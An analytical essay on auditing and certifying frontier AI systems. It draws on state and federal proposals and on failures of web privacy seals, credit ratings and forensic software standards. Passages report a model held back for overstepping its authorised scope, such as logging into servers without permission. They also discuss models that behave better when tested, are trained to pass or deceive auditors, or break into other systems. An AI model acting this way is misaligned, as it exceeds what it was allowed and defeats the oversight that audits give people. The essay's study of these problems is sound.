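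Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports further recommendations. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those who lacked independence or expertise. It would consider assigning auditors to companies, which would address the worry that auditors go easy on companies they hope will hire them again. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and auditors could check those disclosures using the compute accounting in Brundage's higher levels. The state could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. All this would require new legislation.

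The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would embed outside evaluators in frontier companies. Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte sponsor it, and OpenAI supports it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that the bill would write testing requirements into federal law. The bill therefore seems to be mainly about testing models, although evaluators inside a company could also observe its procedures.

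| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What auditors would mainly judge |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | The company's procedures |
| SB 813 | State law | The model |
| AB 1405 | State law | The model's compliance with other state laws |
| California panel's recommendations | Proposals | The model and the company's procedures, with some checking of claims |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | The model |

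Most of these measures therefore require the kind of judgement that opacity makes hardest. An auditor can check whether a company followed its release procedure by reading the records and interviewing the staff. To judge whether the company's model is safe, she needs a definition of safety, a test that measures it and some reason to think the result will hold in actual use. The panel would have the state define safety, but legislation cannot supply the test or the reason to think its result will hold.

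### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, was one of the four experts on California's panel. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had earlier proposed "regulatory markets". They argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, but that companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves.

Under their proposal, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators develop their own tests and detailed requirements, so they have a reason to find cheaper and better methods. The government checks whether each regulator achieves the required outcome and revokes the licences of those that don't. California's plan to license verification organisations is similar, except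 that the state might choose the auditor for the company.

Suppose the government wants driverless taxis to cause no more than one serious injury per million miles. One regulator requires tests on a private track, and another monitors the cars on the road. After 50 million miles under each, the first regulator's cars have caused 20 serious injuries and the second's have caused 90. The government can withdraw the second regulator's licence without understanding neural networks or knowing which kind of test is better in theory.

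This approach works much less well for the dangers that frontier audits mostly address, though it is an attractive answer to opacity because the government would need to judge only results. California law defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. If no such event happens in five years, every regulator has a perfect record, even one that hardly tests anything. The government would then have to judge the regulators by their methods, which would require the expertise it was hoping to buy. It could instead count smaller incidents, such as agents breaking into other companies' systems, but that would work only if regulators and companies reported them honestly and if small incidents had similar causes to large ones.

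### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An agent oversteps its scope if, for example, an engineer asks it to repair one program and it logs in to a server it has no permission to use.

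This case counts against the strongest form of the sceptical argument. People can understand the requirement to stay within an authorised scope, and the tests showed that the model broke it. The company could act on the result without knowing why the model behaved that way. Even if models can recognise tests and behave better in them, a failed test still shows that the model overstepped its limits.

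But certificates go to models that pass, and the case doesn't show how often OpenAI's tests miss a model with the same fault, or how many faulty models have passed them. OpenAI also ran the tests, decided how much overstepping was too much, and had the power to stop the release. An outside auditor would have needed access to the model before its release, a standard for what counts as reliable, and someone willing to act on the findings. On the last point, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, argues in Broadband Breakfast that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools.

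The next version will be harder to judge. If OpenAI trains the model until it passes the tests it failed, the training may have taught it to stay within its authorised scope everywhere, or only in situations that resemble those tests. To tell which, an auditor would need tests that OpenAI had not seen.

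## How a certificate can mislead the people who rely on it

The sceptical argument is that a certificate for a learned system carries little information and misleads the people who trust it. Weak evidence alone doesn't make a certificate misleading. A weak certificate does harm if buyers trust it more than its evidence justifies, or if developers take less care because they have it.

### When a weak certificate does harm

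In the market from the first section, 20 of 100 systems are unacceptable, and the lax certifier passes 12 of them. Suppose a hospital can also try a system on its own records, and this trial catches half of the unacceptable systems and never rejects an acceptable one.

| What the hospital relies on | Good systems left | Bad systems left | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20 | 20% |
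| Its own trial | 80 | 10 | 11% |
| The lax certificate | 76 | 12 | 14% |
| Both | 76 | 6 | 7% |

The certificate helps a hospital that still runs its trial. But if the hospital drops the trial because of the certificate, its risk of buying a bad system rises from 11% to 14%.

Developers can do similar damage if they test less because they expect a certificate to reassure customers anyway. If 30 of 100 systems become unacceptable instead of 20, then 21% of the systems that the lax certifier passes are unacceptable. Buyers who insisted on a certificate would do slightly worse than buyers who picked at random before certificates existed, when 20% of systems were unacceptable.

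### Narrow findings that people read broadly

American crime laboratories use software to judge whether a crime-scene sample could contain a suspect's DNA. Each laboratory has to test the software before using it, and a standard called ASB 018 sets requirements for the tests. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined five reports of these tests. All five could count as compliant, although they fell well short of what the standard's writers wanted.

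For example, the analyst has to enter the number of people whose DNA is in the sample. Two of the laboratories tested the software with the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. In a New York laboratory's test, people had to estimate the number, and they guessed too low for 25 of 40 samples that contained DNA from five people. Good results with the true number are therefore weak evidence of how well the software works when an analyst has to estimate it. Yet in *U.S. v. Anderson*, a federal court counted compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to let a jury see results from such software.

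Jin and colleagues read the standard as permissively as they could, and only one of the five reports claims to comply with it. Two of the researchers also testify often in cases that involve this software. Their study is good evidence of how little the standard requires, but not of how often laboratories do only the minimum.

One remedy is to state the scope of a finding, which has worked in the same field. In two other federal cases, courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested. But this remedy requires the laboratory to state a range and someone to compare the sample with it, which is part of people's jobs in a court. The five reports set no such limits based on the failures they recorded.

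Companies that buy software often have nobody to make this comparison. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* warns that they may accept security reports without checking their scope or method, and may assume that a report on past months describes the system's security today. The AI Assurance Levels would state the auditor's confidence, but that also helps only readers who know what a level 1 audit leaves out.

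### Risky websites and trust seals

Privacy seals on websites provide the clearest measurement of a misleading certificate. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, relied mainly on the sites' own reports about themselves. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked whether sites with TRUSTe's seal deserved more trust than sites without it.

He studied about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested how sites behaved. The software entered a fresh email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on separate virtual computers and looked for spyware.

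| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Trustworthy sites were less than half as likely as untrustworthy ones to have TRUSTe's seal, a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, so a visitor who saw the seal should have become more suspicious. Even the lax certifier's ratio is above 1. Edelman found the same pattern after controlling for a site's popularity and type, and also among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

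If a seal is easy to get, the sites with the most to gain from it are the ones that visitors would otherwise have reason to distrust, a problem economists call adverse selection.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed on average and that every certified site had to change something before it was approved. Both claims could be true without refuting the study. If the 924 certified sites were the 88% of applicants that passed, about 126 others failed. Even if all 126 were bad, which would mean that TRUSTe had caught most of the bad applicants, the sites it approved would still have been worse than uncertified sites.

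A better objection is that SiteAdvisor didn't measure what TRUSTe certified. For instance, TRUSTe's rules set no limit on the number of emails, and registering with one certified site led to 485 emails in a week. Edelman, who discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that people treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct. If so, the seal misled them partly because they thought it covered more than it did.

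People also seem to have acted on such seals. Research he cites found that merchants with seals on comparison-shopping sites could charge more without losing customers. He suggests that many people learn slowly, so later TRUSTe members benefited from the good reputation of early ones. He separately found that none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006, though he had to judge the earlier members by their recent behaviour.

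Adverse selection can occur only if companies choose whether to apply for a certificate. A law requiring every developer above a certain size to undergo an audit would remove that choice, unless companies could decide for themselves whether the law covered them, as employers do under New York City's Local Law 144.

Stricter checks may also help. BBBOnLine evaluated its applicants in more detail and required them to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its better result depends on only three bad sites and could be due to chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate is reversed. The checks were slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman wrote, and it then closed the programme to new applicants.

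### Findings that outlive the system

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that a standard written for one version of an AI system may be useless for the next. It gives the example of ChatGPT, which switched underlying models and gained the ability to read and produce images in less than a year.

A finding can also go out of date while the model stays the same. People assumed that models which only wrote text couldn't carry out multi-step projects. In early 2023, programs such as AutoGPT began linking several copies of a model together to do so. An auditor who had declared such a model incapable of these projects would have been wrong within months, although nobody had retrained it.

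An expiry date limits the damage only if the certifier rechecks the holder before renewing the certificate. TRUSTe advertised that it rechecked its members every year. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that TRUSTe failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe said this was less than 10% of its recertifications in the period. The company, whose seal had cost members up to $7,999 a year, paid $200,000 to settle this and another charge, which is less than $200 for each alleged missed check.

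Certificates would be safer if they expired unless renewed. Tying a certificate to a version number would also end it whenever the developer updated the model, but that would not have helped with AutoGPT, because the version number could have stayed the same.

### Tests that become targets

Manheim and colleagues make the strongest case for the sceptic's final claim, arguing that current approaches to auditing AI "can be actively harmful", partly because of how developers respond to a standard. If a standard sets a maximum score for bias and reducing bias costs money, developers have a reason to stop just below the maximum. If they also test a model repeatedly against a simple audit and adjust it each time, they may train it to pass without removing the danger or, in the worst case, to deceive its testers. Passing the audit could then make everyone complacent.

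Designing a product to pass its test is less of a problem with a water pipe, because a pipe that survives the pressure test can withstand that pressure. But a network, like the one that looks for stripes, can pass its test without having the quality the test is meant to check.

Manheim and colleagues also object to audits that form part of product development, where the auditor finds a fault, the company trains it away, and the public sees a clean result. People want companies to fix the faults that auditors find, but publishing only the later result can mislead. Suppose a model has ten faults and the audit finds four. The company fixes those four, and the auditor repeats the tests and finds nothing. The model is better, but a reader who sees only the second result may think it has no faults. If she had also seen the first result and knew that the audit finds about 40% of faults, she would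 estimate that six remained.

Publishing failures would give readers this missing information, so Manheim and colleagues want auditors to report faults even if the company fixed them before release. They point out that financial auditors report material misrepresentations instead of just having the company correct them. Auditors could publish what went wrong but keep the test itself private, so that developers can't train their systems on it.

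Publishing complaints can also expose a certifier that rarely fails anyone. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints about TRUSTe's members since January 2003, and TRUSTe had concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. But TRUSTe was responsible for publishing the complaints, and it stopped updating its list between June 2004 and spring 2006. Edelman suggests that regulators could collect and publish complaints instead, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines.

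The case that AI audits are already doing harm rests mostly on arguments about incentives and comparisons with industries such as mining and chocolate. Manheim and colleagues don't measure the harm. They want a permanent board to keep audit standards up to date, rather than fewer audits, and they want companies, auditors, regulators and the public to take part.

### Auditors who need their clients

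Keller Scholl's 2026 essay *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* argues against letting AI developers choose among licensed auditors. His main comparison is with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid the agencies to rate the bundles. If an agency's employee thought a bundle didn't deserve AAA, the safest rating, the bank went to a more compliant agency.

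The government had certified these agencies, just as it would license the AI auditors. Scholl argues that the agencies still had no reason to be strict. They would have lost customers immediately if they had been, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten their survival.

A developer who can choose among auditors can mislead buyers even if all the auditors are honest. The strict certifier in the first section passes 5% of bad systems. If a developer can try five equally strict certifiers whose mistakes are independent, and shows buyers only a pass, a bad system will get at least one pass 23% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 19 to about 4.4.

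Customers don't always push for strictness either. People who buy a building usually want it to meet strict fire codes, because they don't want it to burn down. Scholl thinks that some buyers of AI might prefer a lenient auditor, since much of the possible damage would fall on others.

He gives no data on credit ratings, and one of his examples partly counts against his argument. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost its customers after its auditing failure at Enron. But he adds that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left, and that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000.

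SOC 2 reports, in which accounting firms assess how well a company protects data, show signs of a similar problem. *Rubber-Stamp Audits* (Kelly, 2026) warns company boards about "audit mills" that sell cheap and easy assurance. Delve, a start-up that promised to use AI agents to speed up compliance work, told Inc. in January 2026 that it had over 1,000 customers. A whistleblower later alleged that Delve had fabricated evidence and produced fraudulent audit reports for hundreds of them. Mondaq notes that Delve disputes parts of this account, so the case doesn't yet establish much.

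If a regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common fund, developers could no longer shop for a lenient one. Scholl objects that this would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. Auditors would no longer compete for clients, but the regulator could make them compete at detecting faults by testing them on a mixture of sound models and models with planted faults, then giving more work to those who did well.

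Assignment wouldn't remove every form of dependence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes auditing whether AI companies still understand the research they delegate to AI agents, points out that auditors may also depend on a company to voluntarily give them access to its data and models. An auditor who fears losing that access has a reason to be lenient even if someone else pays her, so she would need a legal right to access.

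Someone also has to audit the auditors. This already happens to some extent in accounting, where firms review one another's work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the American accountants' professional body has told these reviewers to look for risks at firms that do many SOC 2 audits. But government certification didn't make the credit rating agencies strict, so an overseer who only checks qualifications and paperwork would probably miss lenient auditing. Overseers may also miss fraud. Brundage and colleagues note that audits in other fields have a poor record of detecting it.

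### Legal protection

Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, proposes that developers who choose to be certified should get partial protection from lawsuits. This protection could make them less careful. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing $100 million in damage, and a $2 million test would prevent it. If the developer has to pay for the damage, the test saves the developer $5 million on average, which is more than it costs. If a certificate protects the developer from 80% of the claim, the test saves only $1 million on average, so the developer loses money by running it.

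Scholl criticises Fathom's proposal but gives no example of legal protection making a developer careless, so that risk is only a prediction. Protection might still be worth offering if it persuaded developers to accept a demanding audit they would otherwise refuse. If the audit were lenient, the public would give up compensation and get little in return.

Lawmakers could instead leave the developer fully liable and make the certifier liable too. TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, so it could collect a fee for each seal and largely ignore the consequences of a mistake. Edelman suggests holding certifiers liable for their worst mistakes if they failed to take reasonable care. This would give them a reason to check properly, although it would make certificates more expensive.

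### What opacity adds

Certificates for websites, loans and DNA software misled people even though certifying them did not require interpreting a neural network. Whatever the product, buyers can misread a certificate's scope, risky firms can seek certification, clients can look for a lenient auditor, and legal protection can make manufacturers careless. Certifying only systems that people can understand would leave all these problems in place.

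Opacity contributes more directly to the other two mechanisms. An engineer can't tell from retrained weights whether an old finding still applies. The weights also don't show whether training has removed a fault or only taught the model to pass the test.

Opacity also prolongs the problems that affect every product, because buyers and auditors find errors late. If a certified coffee pot gives people electric shocks, its certifier will soon hear about it. A hiring tool may reject good applicants for years without anyone noticing, since the employer never finds out how well they would have worked. Meanwhile, a lenient auditor keeps her reputation and clients. A commenter on Scholl's essay pointed out that the credit rating agencies could at least have read all the loan records.

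### What buyers would rely on instead

Most buyers can't investigate a system thoroughly themselves, so without certificates they would have to rely on developers' claims. JD Supra quotes an FTC attorney explaining that consumers often rely on privacy seals because they can't test companies' claims. Almost any developer will say that its system is safe, so that claim is weaker evidence (a likelihood ratio close to 1) than the lax certifier's certificate (1.6).

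But buyers may believe a certificate more readily than an advertisement. The hospital that distrusts the developer's claims and runs its own trial ends up with a bad system 11% of the time, compared with 14% if it relies on the lax certificate. A small clinic that can't run a trial has a 20% chance of buying a bad system without the certificate, so even the lax certificate makes it safer, provided that developers don't become less careful and the worst developers aren't the most eager to apply. The worst websites do seem to have been the most eager to get TRUSTe's seal, and a visitor who looked for the seal was more likely to end up on an untrustworthy site than one who ignored it.
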